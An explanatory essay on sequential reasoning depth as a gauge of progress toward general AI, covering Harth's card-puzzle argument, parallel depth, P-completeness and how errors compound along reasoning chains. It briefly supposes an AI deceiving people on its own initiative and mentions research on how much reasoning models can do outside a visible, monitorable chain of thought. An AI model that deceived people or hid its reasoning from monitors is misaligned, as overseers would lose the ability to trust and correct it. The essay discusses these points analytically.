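# Sequential reasoning depth as a measure of progress toward general AI

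## The argument from few reasoning steps to distant AGI

Sequential reasoning depth is the number of reasoning steps, each depending on the one before, that a person or an AI model can carry out correctly. It matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at intellectual work in general, because hard research seems to take very long chains of such steps. In the February 2025 post *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, independent researcher Rafael Harth used the measure to argue that AGI was probably more than ten years away. He explained the idea with a card puzzle.

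Seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four cards side by side each sit between two cards that show the same number, while the other three each sit between two cards that show different numbers. The task is to name seven numbers that fit.

If every card is 0, all seven cards have matching neighbours, but the puzzle allows only four. Changing one card still leaves five, because in 0-0-0-0-0-0-X the odd card itself sits between two 0s. Suppose instead that only cards 2 to 5 have matching neighbours. Then cards 1, 3 and 5 must be equal, and so must cards 2, 4 and 6, but the two groups can differ. The first six cards can therefore alternate, and the seventh can take a third value, giving 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. Cards 6, 7 and 1 now have unlike neighbours, as required.

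Harth doubts that anyone could see this in a single step, though many people could get there with a little thought. Each thought uses the result of the previous one, which is what he means by sequential reasoning. He chose the puzzle because it is about as easy as such a problem can be while probably being unlike anything in a model's training text.

He then gave it to several AI models. In April 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 immediately guessed a wrong answer. After OpenAI updated GPT-4 on 13 June 2023, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. It still failed in the transcript he presents, but he reports that it occasionally succeeded, which the old version never did. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a very long transcript and found the key idea several times, but still submitted a wrong solution. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, solved the puzzle.

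This evidence comes from one puzzle and a handful of transcripts. Harth used the first transcript that each model gave him, which prevents cherry-picking but doesn't rule out luck. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on a much broader set of tasks, with mixed results. The June version did better on questions that require several linked facts. But it had also become less likely to reason step by step when the prompt asked it to, which partly explains why its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. These results give little support to the idea that the June update was a general turn toward sequential reasoning. Harth ranks the update as a larger advance than the later move from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1. He admits that this ranking is highly unusual, and his thesis doesn't depend on it.

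### How language models came to reason in steps

Writing things out can help a language model because it lets the model perform more operations in a row. The model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It then appends that token and runs again on the lengthened text. Each run is called a forward pass. The text enters a stack of layers as numbers, each layer works on the output of the layer below, and a prediction comes out at the top. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass can perform only so many operations in sequence. A model that answers the card puzzle straight away has to do nearly all of the work in very few passes.

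A chain of thought gets around this limit. The model writes an intermediate conclusion A, rereads the problem with A, writes B, rereads the problem with A and B, and so on. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that if the model writes T tokens, the information in the question goes through T forward passes in sequence, with the written tokens carrying results from one pass to the next. The paper also describes an experiment with small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. The networks had to combine a long list of operations in the right order, as one must to follow a ball through a series of cup swaps. With a chain of thought, they reached perfect accuracy at every input length. When the experimenters erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance.

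Within a single pass through a transformer, results only travel upward through the layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) points out that a result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only through the written text, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to go through that text. The length of reasoning a model can do without writing out the steps depends on its architecture. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) call this length "opaque serial depth" in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, and they expect architectures with internal loops to have more of it.

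A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Harth divides the history of language models by how they handled problems like the card puzzle. Models up to the early GPT-4 guessed. Models from the June 2023 update through o1 tried to write down a chain, and one wrong step ruined everything after it. DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's o3 also check whether the conclusion holds, and go back and try again when it doesn't. He took this last change seriously because AI companies had found what he regards as the real bottleneck and were putting tremendous effort into it.

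### The premises and the scale

Harth nonetheless concluded that AGI was far off. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI requires long chains of dependent reasoning steps.
2. The best models of early 2025 manage about four.
3. People can make progress on a problem indefinitely, given the time.
4. Nothing entitles us to expect a sudden jump from few steps to many.
5. So AGI within ten years is unlikely.

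Whether AGI requires long chains of reasoning depends on what AGI means. Harth defines it as AI that outperforms what a smart person can figure out in ten years, as opposed to ten minutes. Most tests demand far less. He thinks that people and models can guess the answers to a surprising number of questions in one take, including many IQ test items and most benchmark questions, so a model can look human-level while doing hardly any sequential reasoning. In his view, hard research questions require more of it, and so would any scheme by which an AI deceived people on its own initiative.

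Harth places models and people on a scale measured in consecutive reasoning steps. He contrasts it with an older view that he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI. On that view, the least and most intelligent humans are so close together that AI should pass both almost at once. On Harth's scale, DeepSeek and o3 are at 4 and people are at infinity, so AI is still far from human level.

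Harth writes that he "pulled these numbers out of my hat" and that one could dispute any of them. He also warns that the scale isn't linear, because getting from 0 to 1 takes a system that can produce sensible thoughts in the first place, and this may be more than half of the total difficulty. He uses infinity loosely, to mean that people could keep making progress if they had unlimited time. The 4 seems inconsistent with another passage in the post, where he calls models strong at one step and "potentially" at two or three. The two remarks are compatible if models do one step dependably and four steps some of the time, but he never states the success rate at which a step counts as done.

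Harth also counts only what a model does by itself. Developers can wrap a model in scaffolding, software that splits a big task into small ones and calls the model on each. He excludes these systems because he thinks working out how to split the task is usually the hardest part. This is reasonable if a human designs the split, but it is less clear whether to exclude a model that designs its own.

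The premise about jumps puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects rapid progress. Models had only just started to reason sequentially, and Harth believes people do it by other means, so the human case gives no reason to expect the next stretch to be quick. He accepts that the argument would change if sequential reasoning turned out to be a single trick, in which case models could go from 4 steps to 1,000 within two years, or if someone invented a more brain-like kind of AI. In the discussion below the post, he added that two or three years might be enough to mostly confirm or refute the single-trick view, which makes this part of the argument unusually easy to check.

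### Thought generation and thought assessment

Harth bases the scale on his belief that the human brain has two separate components for intellectual work. Thought generation is unconscious and produces the thoughts that pop into one's head. Thought assessment is conscious and deliberate, as when someone mulls over an idea and gradually notices that it is worse than it first seemed. He thinks language models have the generator but no specialised assessor. They can still do some assessment by feeding their own output back in, but it is unclear how far that will take them.

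Harth credits his central comparison to Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), an essay about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Constantin observed that GPT-2's text reads very naturally to someone who is only skimming. Harth takes from the essay that such a model resembles a tired person who isn't paying attention, and he likens later models to someone clever and well-read who says the first thing that comes to mind. He also uses the comparison to explain why older forecasts of a rapid sweep past human intelligence looked half right. Thought generation did go from subhuman to superhuman in a few years, but overall performance lagged because improving only one of two components brings diminishing returns.

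The most obvious objection is to the claim about the brain. The human neocortex handles perception, language and higher thought, and one hypothesis holds that it consists of much the same general-purpose modules throughout. Alex Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* lists this question among the background variables for forecasting AGI. If the hypothesis is right, a general learning system may pick up assessment with little specialised machinery. Evolution offers some support, since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only a few million years ago, which left little time for an entirely new organ of thought to evolve. A commenter raised the uniformity objection with Harth, and they agreed that it was a crux. Harth replied, in *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*, that he thinks the brain has a great deal of specialised architecture for assessment, and that otherwise he probably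 wouldn't consider assessment so difficult.

The commenter cited Steven Byrnes for the uniform cortex, while Harth's post cites him in defence of separate processes for generation and assessment. Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* argues that the brain combines large-scale learning algorithms, such as those in the cortex, with specific evolved reflexes, such as those in the hypothalamus and brainstem. This is compatible with both readings, since a brain with a uniform cortex could still have special machinery for judging thoughts elsewhere. But even a firm finding that the brain has such machinery would not show that an artificial system needs a copy of it.

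Harth says "I agree" to the criticism that his account is vague and poorly justified. He says he chose to publish with a "shaky foundation" because a proper defence would run past 20,000 words. The only evidence he offers is that language models resemble inattentive people and that his theory explains, after the fact, why models weren't already superhuman. He told one critic that rejecting the conclusion on these grounds was "completely fair". He has also acknowledged that he wants language models to matter less than they do, and that he worries this clouds his judgment.

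If the theory is wrong, most of the argument still stands. The claim that research takes long dependent chains doesn't depend on how the brain works. Neither does the claim that models of early 2025 managed about four steps, which anyone can test. It is also common observation that people can keep at a problem for years, whatever the mechanism. But the premise about jumps would be weaker. If assessment has no special machinery behind it, then a general learner has already acquired it once, and the kind of training that produced R1 might continue to produce more of it. Harth could no longer say that people are a special case, though he could still say that no one has shown a jump is coming.

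He also has a reason to expect slow progress that doesn't depend on the brain. DeepSeek's R1 kept double-checking even the things it had got right, which suggested to him that difficulty grows exponentially with the length of an argument. A commenter gave a more mundane explanation, that R1 kept rechecking because its training didn't reward brevity and so rechecking carried no penalty. A single long transcript isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but measuring success on reasoning chains of known length could be.

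### What the measure has to answer

Such a measurement requires first deciding what counts as a step. Harth gives a second solution to the card puzzle that takes no insight. He labels the cards A-B-C-D-E-F-G, turns the condition on the four special cards into four equations, and applies them one at a time. After four substitutions, the result is A-B-A-B-A-F-B, the same pattern as before. The substitutions work in any order, and only two of them form a chain (the fifth card copies the third, which copies the first), so by the definition of sequential reasoning this part of the solution has a depth of two. Writing down the equations is surely also a step, and someone who starts from a row of zeros and has to backtrack will take more steps. Harth also suspects that steps differ in kind, and that inventing new concepts is the hardest kind for models.

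It is also unclear whether one can count steps the same way for people and models. The scale allows people unlimited time but models only a single reply. A commenter objected that people without paper, whiteboards or colleagues can't do very many steps before they slip. Harth accepted this but thought it hardly mattered, since someone who works on a problem for a month will catch most of the slips along the way. But a model that checks its conclusion and starts again is doing something similar, and the scale rates it at 4. There may be no common scale to find. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes a "linear model" behind much discussion of AI progress, in which all intelligent beings can be roughly placed in a single ranking from less to more intelligent. Harth's scale still uses a single ranking, though it is based on steps instead of intelligence.

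A count of reasoning steps doesn't by itself give a date for AGI. The premises set a starting point and a distant goal and rule out a jump between them, but steady growth can be fast or slow. In the comments, Harth rejected the idea that progress would double at fixed intervals and expected perhaps one more reliable step every so many months. Going from 4 steps to 1,000 takes 996 single additions, or 83 years at one a month, but only eight doublings, or four years at two a year.

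## What counts as a step

Computer scientists count dependent steps with a method they developed for machines with many processors. They draw a computation as a graph in which each node is one operation, such as adding two numbers, and an arrow runs from each operation to any that needs its result. In *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs define work as the total number of operations and depth as the longest chain of dependencies among them. Course notes from the University of Washington describe depth as the time the computation would take on an unlimited number of processors.

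Sequential reasoning depth is depth in this sense, but observations of people usually measure something closer to work. Someone who thinks alone, one thought at a time, has to think every thought in sequence, whether or not it depends on the one before. From ten years of research we can therefore learn a good deal about the amount of work in a problem, but only an upper limit on its depth.

### The route taken and the shortest route

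Adding eight numbers with a running total takes seven additions, and each one after the first needs the total before it, so the work and the depth are both 7. Adding them in pairs takes four additions in the first round, two in the second, and one in the third, so the work is still 7 but the depth is 3. Each round halves the list, so a million numbers take 999,999 additions in a row with a running total but 20 rounds with pairing.

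The minimum depth of a task depends on which operations count as one step. If each addition combines two numbers, adding eight numbers takes at least three rounds, because a result can draw on at most two of the original numbers after one round and four after two. The depth would be 1 on a machine that could add all eight in one operation.

A network's measured depth depends on which operations count as a step, so *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* fixes the permitted operations before measuring depth. It allows simple operations on two numbers, such as adding them or taking the larger, and certain functions of a single number. One example is a tiny neural network with two hidden layers and an output layer. Its depth is 3 when counted in layers, but the upper bound is 9 when counted in permitted operations, because a layer typically multiplies, then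 sums, then applies a function to the sum.

The paper then defines the depth of a function as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, where a circuit is a graph of permitted operations. It also limits the circuit's size. Without that limit, a table of answers for every possible input would count as a method, and no function could be much deeper than the length of its input.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so the paper uses upper bounds instead, which require only one working circuit. The same goes for reasoning in general. A twelve-step solution proves that twelve steps are enough, but proving that all twelve are necessary requires ruling out every shorter method, including those nobody has thought of.

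A task can seem to need a long sequence of steps only because of how one first thought about it. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) illustrates this with a fable about an engineer who wants to sort a list on a computer with a vast number of processors. She splits the list among the processors, has each sort its share, and merges the results. The last merge goes through the whole list item by item, so beyond a certain point extra processors barely help. Then she realises that she can find an item's place in the sorted list by counting the items smaller than it. This lets her compare every pair at once and add up the results in a tree. For 1,000 items, that takes about a million comparisons, all in one round, followed by ten rounds of addition.

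Harth's premise that AGI requires long chains is a claim about the minimum depth needed. The long routes people took to past discoveries don't establish it on their own, since shorter routes may have existed. Harth's card puzzle, for example, has a methodical solution with a shorter chain than most people would use.

### Following links in a table

Some tasks look inherently sequential. For example, a table might have 100 numbered entries, each naming another entry, and the task might be to start at entry 17 and follow eight links. Each look-up has to finish before the next can begin, because its result determines where to look next. The obvious method has a work of 8 and a depth of 8.

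One can still take a shortcut by following the links from every entry at once. In the first round, one replaces each entry's pointer with its target's pointer, so that every entry points two links ahead. Repeating this on the new table gives pointers that reach four links ahead, and a third round gives eight, so entry 17 now points to the answer. The depth is 3 rounds, but the work has risen from 8 look-ups to 300, nearly all of them for starting points other than entry 17.

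The trick works because one can join two stretches of a path before knowing where the path begins. It still works if the table changes from one link to the next, because one can merge neighbouring tables in pairs. The cup-swap task in *Ceiling of a Task* has this structure. Each swap is a small table of which cup goes where, and the number of rounds needed to merge all the swaps in pairs grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. The small transformers in that experiment failed without their written chain, but this doesn't show that the task needs one step per swap.

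### Problems with no known shortcut

Merging tables becomes impractical when the tables get too large. A logic circuit is a network of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The circuit value problem is to find a circuit's final output from its wiring diagram and input bits. The direct method evaluates each gate once its inputs are ready. For a circuit with 1,000 gates, the work is 1,000 gate evaluations, and the depth is the number of gates on the longest path through the wiring, which may be nearly 1,000.

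A circuit that is one long row of gates, each taking the previous output and one new input bit, still has a shortcut. Once the input bits are filled in, each gate is a table with two entries, one for an incoming 0 and one for an incoming 1, and one can merge these tables in pairs. But if 50 wires connect each stage to the next, each table needs an entry for every combination of 50 bits. That is more than a quadrillion entries, too many for the shortcut to be practical.

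The formal version of this difficulty is P-completeness. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Some of these problems, including addition and sorting, also belong to the class NC, which means they have highly parallel solutions. In such a solution, the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and the number of rounds no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. A problem in P is P-complete if one can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. The circuit value problem is P-complete because one can write out, as a circuit, any computation that solves a problem in P. A highly parallel method for evaluating arbitrary circuits would therefore give a highly parallel method for every problem in P.

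Greenlaw and colleagues catalogue P-complete problems from logic, geometry, algebra, games and other fields, and report that algorithm designers have failed to find a highly parallel solution to any of them. This is strong circumstantial evidence that P does not equal NC, but the question remains open.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many of the problems people want AI to solve are inherently serial, meaning they have no highly parallel solution. They illustrate this with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may take the same total computation, but many blanks in the easy puzzles can be filled in independently, so more processors help. In the hard puzzle, each blank depends on others. They conjecture that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting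 bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

Liu and colleagues make a stronger case for some of these than for others. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change state according to their neighbours. One of them, Rule 110, has only eight local rules but can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting it would be a shortcut for any computation. Idealised billiard balls can also emulate any computer by bouncing off each other and off walls. For sequential decisions, Liu and colleagues construct particular problems and prove that even an approximately optimal policy for them is inherently serial, given the usual assumption about P.

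The argument about mathematics is looser. One can write a grade-school word problem as a graph of arithmetic operations, and evaluating an arbitrary graph of this kind is P-complete. This matters only if the word problems contain arbitrarily complex graphs. When each intermediate result is used in just one later calculation, the graph is a tree, and there are fast parallel methods for evaluating trees. P-completeness also concerns how the required computation grows with input size, so it can't establish how many steps a particular ten-line question needs.

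In experiments by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck on four sets of mathematics problems, models that wrote one longer chain of reasoning did better than models that used the same total number of tokens to make several shorter attempts and take a majority vote. But voting is a crude way to use parallel computation, since the attempts never share their intermediate results. The experiments leave open how well models would do with a better way of dividing the work between parallel attempts.

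Liu and colleagues concede that their claims are about the worst case. A parallel method may solve most instances that come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer. They also mention a general way to reduce depth by doing more total work, which is to guess the whole chain and check all its links at once. Checking is shallow because the guess already includes each link's supposed input. But if each link has a 50% chance of being guessed correctly, a chain of ten links takes about 1,000 guesses on average, and a chain of twenty takes about a million. A system with good intuition would need far fewer, which is one reason it can look as if it had reasoned.

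Conversely, a process can go through many dependent steps and gain very little depth. A diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, starts from noise and cleans it up over many rounds, each working on the output of the last. Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network has a fixed depth, even infinitely many rounds don't let the model solve problems beyond the reach of fixed-depth circuits. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an output whose complexity doesn't grow with the problem. The result fits a language-modelling experiment by others in which 32 rounds did about as well as 1,024, even though counting rounds would give the longer run 32 times the depth.

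Harth's first premise is therefore plausible but unquantified. If hard research contains inherently serial problems, running more copies of a model in parallel won't make up for short chains of reasoning. But how long the chains must be depends heavily on what the reasoner already knows.

### How a concept packs many steps into one

Someone who has learned the multiplication table gets from 7 × 8 to 56 in one step, while someone who has to add up seven 8s needs six additions. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Harth argues that most human intellectual work condenses steps in this way. He thinks people are remarkably bad at long chains of explicit reasoning, but that their work implicitly uses hundreds or thousands of steps hidden in high-level concepts.

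His example is a two-line proof by OpenAI's GPT-4o about abelian groups. An abelian group is a collection of things you can add and subtract, where the order of addition makes no difference. The theorem is that every such group with more than one element has a map into a certain fixed group that respects addition and doesn't send everything to zero. A standard choice for that fixed group is the fractions with whole numbers ignored, so that 1/2 + 1/2 = 0.

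The proof cites the theory of Pontryagin duality and then the fact that the fixed group is an "injective cogenerator". "Cogenerator" effectively means that every nonzero abelian group has a map of the required kind into the fixed group, which is nearly all the proof has to show. The proof is therefore a single look-up for a reader who knows the term.

Without the term, one has to build the map. Pick a nonzero element x. If n is the smallest number of copies of x that add up to zero, send x to 1/n. If no number of copies adds up to zero, send x to 1/2. This settles the value of every multiple of x. Next, take another element y. If some multiple of y already has a value, find the smallest such multiple, say m copies, and send y to a fraction that gives this value when multiplied by m. Such a fraction always exists, because any fraction can be divided by m. If no multiple of y has a value yet,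 send y to 0. Continue in the same way with the next element until the map covers the whole group.

Each extension of the map builds on the one before, so a group generated by 50 elements may take 50 rounds by this route. For groups that need infinitely many generators, mathematicians use Zorn's lemma, a general principle that replaces the infinite series of extensions with one step. The same theorem can thus have a depth of 1, about 50, or more if the reader must also prove the facts about fractions, depending on what the reader may take as given.

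Harth says GPT-4 could produce such a proof only because it had inherited 99% of the work through concepts in its training data. The figure is rhetorical, but the point is sound and also applies to people. A mathematician who writes "injective cogenerator" doesn't rebuild the theory each time. Stored knowledge acts like the giant table that the circuit definition excludes, and there is no agreed limit on how much of it a person or model may use.

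### Three types of reasoning

Harth suggests that sequential reasoning may be too broad a category, and divides it into three types, each contained in the one before:

- **Type A** is dependent reasoning of any kind, such as working out which cards in his puzzle must be equal, or seeing that a chess move is bad because of what it allows.
- **Type B** is reasoning whose correctness is hard to check. One of his examples is retreating a bishop in chess, without help from a chess engine, so that it can take up a useful defensive square several moves later.
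- **Type C** is forming a new concept in order to think better about a problem. Someone had to come up with "dietary fibre", for instance, which groups many different molecules under one term that makes nutrition easier to discuss.

In February 2025 he thought models could do a little of type A, and were arguably significantly worse at B and worse still at C. He found the boundaries hard to apply. Models labelled the seven cards with letters, which looks like forming a concept, but they had seen that technique millions of times in training. They could also play some chess, which involves type B, but again they had trained on a lot of relevant data. He considered type C the key to long autonomous research, which he said models clearly couldn't yet do.

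The types don't form a scale of depth. Type B is defined by the lack of a check, and a single judgement that nobody can verify may be harder than a hundred easily checked substitutions. Type C distorts the count, because a good new concept shortens every later chain that uses it. A reasoner who forms concepts well will therefore need fewer steps for the same result, and a system that solves a problem in 12 steps may well be a better reasoner than one that takes 400.

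Harth sees another obstacle to type C. While a model reasons, its activations (the temporary numbers that pass through its layers) change, but its weights (the permanent numbers set in training) do not. He thinks changing activations alone is probably not enough to form and absorb new concepts unless the model can process a very large amount of text at once, though he treats this limitation as a detail. A commenter thought it might be the main obstacle and that sequential reasoning might be the wrong thing to focus on, since reasoning models seemed to handle sequential reasoning well if they had already learned the necessary concepts.

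### The tower of concepts

Another commenter questioned whether "sequential" is the right word for what people do. The commenter said Harth's use of it also covers how a child learns addition, then multiplication, then the distributive law, then modular arithmetic, each relying on what came before. The commenter preferred a vertical metaphor, of things building on other things, and noted that even ordinary tool use rests on giant towers of such things. Models can handle modular arithmetic too, but people built that tower and gave it to them. The commenter doubted that language models, including o3, could have built it from scratch, and didn't expect them to without a new AI paradigm.

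The objection targets Harth's wording more than his conclusion, but it weakens his measure. If human achievement consists mostly of building concepts, a model could get much better at long chains of type A reasoning without coming any closer to what people do. Harth replied that the two kinds of reasoning are related in an important way, even if forming concepts may be qualitatively harder. He places himself near the middle between two extremes, using type A alone to forecast models and treating progress on type A as basically uninteresting.

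He doesn't say how the two are related, which would be the most useful thing to know. One plausible link is that people often find a concept by first doing a lot of type A reasoning about many particular cases, then noticing what the cases share. No single person built the tower, either. Each generation received most of it ready-made, as models did, and added a little. It is fair to judge a model by how much it can add, but a test can't measure that if everything needed is already in the prompt.

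### What a step count has to state

A claim that a model can do four steps, or forty, is meaningful only if we know what counts as a step, which might be one addition of two numbers or one whole thought. The claim should also state which operations the model is allowed to use, since a model that can run a program may do a thousand additions in what looks like one step. It should state what stored knowledge the model can draw on, because a remembered theorem can replace fifty steps. It should also state whether parts of the task can be done in parallel, because a model may then solve a chain of eight links in only three rounds of computation.

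Harth's figure of 4 meets few of these conditions. His unit seems to be a thought, which he doesn't define. His choice of an unfamiliar puzzle does limit the help that models get from stored knowledge. But for people he also counts the concepts they would form along the way, while the 4 describes how far a model gets with the concepts it already has. The gap between 4 for models and infinity for people therefore combines a difference in chain length with a difference in whether new concepts are allowed.

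## How errors build up along a chain of steps

After watching DeepSeek's R1 recheck its work, Harth suspected that the difficulty of an argument grows exponentially with its length. In the simplest model of error, the chance of success falls exponentially with length. Suppose an AI model carries out each step correctly with probability p, mistakes occur independently, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting through two steps is then p × p, and through n steps it is pⁿ. At 90% per step, a chain of ten steps succeeds 35% of the time and a chain of twenty succeeds 12% of the time.

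The step horizon is the n at which this chance falls to a chosen level s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Per-step accuracy p | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. For example, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

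The success level matters just as much. Harth reports a figure of 4 steps without giving a success level. If it is a 50% horizon, the model gets about 84% of steps right. If it is a 99% horizon, the model gets 99.75% of steps right, and its 50% horizon is 276 steps.

The formula also bears on Harth's expectation of perhaps one more reliable step every so many months. Extending the 50% horizon from 4 steps to 5 requires cutting the error rate by about a fifth, from 15.9% to 12.9%. Extending it from 100 to 101 requires a cut of only 1%. Adding steps at a steady pace would thus mean smaller and smaller relative cuts in the error rate. If developers instead halve the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Measuring p over time would show which pattern holds.

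### One formula, two conclusions

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue against models that generate text token by token. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a keynote he gave that year, records the argument, and his Harvard lecture slides of the same title (LeCun, 2024) give it in detail. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts quoted on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can make e smaller but denied that it can eliminate the problem. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive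 LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) adopted LeCun's simplifying assumptions but concluded, more optimistically, that once per-step accuracy is high, tiny gains in it greatly lengthen the horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 512 steps gets 99.86% of steps right, and one with a horizon of 1,024 gets 99.93% right. The difference would be barely visible on a test of single steps, although the second model can do tasks twice as long. Progress can therefore seem to be running out on short benchmarks while the length of feasible tasks keeps doubling.

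The two conclusions are compatible. At any fixed error rate above zero, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail, but real tasks are finite, so a model only needs a horizon longer than the task. LeCun's version also counts tokens rather than steps, and a single reasoning step may take a hundred tokens. If the per-token error rate e were 1%, a model would have an even chance of going wrong within 69 tokens, less than a long paragraph. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and then give the right answer, so either e is far below 1% or most wrong tokens do no lasting harm.

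### Constant and independent errors

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the formula's assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model can't recover from them.

The error rate almost certainly varies between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replaces the single rate with two, a higher one for a few "key tokens" on which the rest of the text depends and a much lower one for all the others. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the others have a 0.001% error rate. The answer is then correct 81% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. But if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, the chance of a correct answer still falls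 exponentially with length, only more slowly. The two-rate formula mostly shifts the count from all tokens to key tokens, which are closer to reasoning steps than ordinary tokens are.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Without this assumption, long chains can be more likely to succeed. For example, a model might misunderstand the task in 10% of its runs, get every step wrong in those runs, and make no errors otherwise. Its average per-step accuracy would be 90%, which gives a horizon of 7 steps under the formula, but it would complete chains of any length 90% of the time.

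Sinha and colleagues found a different kind of dependence, self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context. This lowers the average accuracy of later steps and makes recovery harder. It can't lower the chance of a flawless chain, because it only takes effect after an error.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the error rate can rise along a chain even before the first mistake, which makes long flawless chains less likely. On repetitive tasks, accuracy dropped sharply at lengths of typically 10 to 300 steps, far short of the 100,000 or so tokens that the models could take in. The paper explains the drop by letting errors at different positions influence one another, with equations borrowed from the physics of magnets. These equations fit text generation imperfectly because the influence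 in them runs both ways, while a later token can't affect an earlier one.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose another mechanism in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. Small errors in attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, roughly the amount of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some deviations. If the error rate rises with length in this way, a horizon calculated from accuracy on short chains will be too long.

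### What checking does to the horizon

The assumption that a model can't repair its errors matters most, because even modest checking changes the horizon a great deal. Suppose a check catches a wrong step with probability d, never rejects a correct one, and the model redoes whatever the check rejects. An attempt is correct with probability p, wrong and unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and wrong and caught with probability (1 − p)d. In the last case the model starts the step again, so only the other two outcomes can end it. The error rate among finished steps is therefore

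(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − p)d).

With p = 0.99 and d = 0.9, this comes to about 0.1%, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 687. Redoing steps adds little work, since the model redoes fewer than one in a hundred, but it also has to run the checks. When errors are rare, checking multiplies the horizon by about 1/(1 − d). A check that catches half of all errors doubles the horizon, and one that catches 99% makes it about a hundred times longer.

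Even if the same check also rejects a tenth of correct steps, the horizon is still 618, and these false alarms add only about 12% to the number of attempts. R1's habit of rechecking things it had got right is therefore weak evidence that long arguments are hopelessly hard. With the check, success still falls exponentially with length, but about ten times more slowly than without it.

In these terms, Harth's "thought assessment" is d. His claim that language models have no specialised assessor then means that their d is low, and one can measure d without knowing anything about the brain.

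A model can also notice and repair an error several steps after making it. Miranda describes this as a process with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model on track goes off with probability e at each step, and a model off track returns with probability r. In the long run, the model goes off track and returns equally often, so the share of time on track is r/(e + r). With e = 1% and r = 10%, the success rate levels off at about 91% as the chain grows instead of falling to zero, provided that old errors stay as easy to repair as new ones. Miranda proposes testing whether this two-state description fits language models better when they work with a strict checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean.

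These gains depend on the check and the retry being good enough. Retrying doesn't fix an error that the model repeats every time. If one step in a thousand has such an error, the horizon can't exceed 693 steps, even if the check catches every other error. Some steps also have no usable check, like the hard-to-verify judgements in Harth's type B. If half of all steps can't be verified, checking the other half perfectly only raises the horizon from 69 steps to 138. And a wrong plan can pass every check on its individual steps. Someone who tries to prove a theorem with an approach that can't work may write pages of valid deductions before finding this out.

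### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took error correction to an extreme with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand mistakes.

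The experimenters gave each move to a fresh call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. Each call received only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call. This kept the model's context short and free of old errors.

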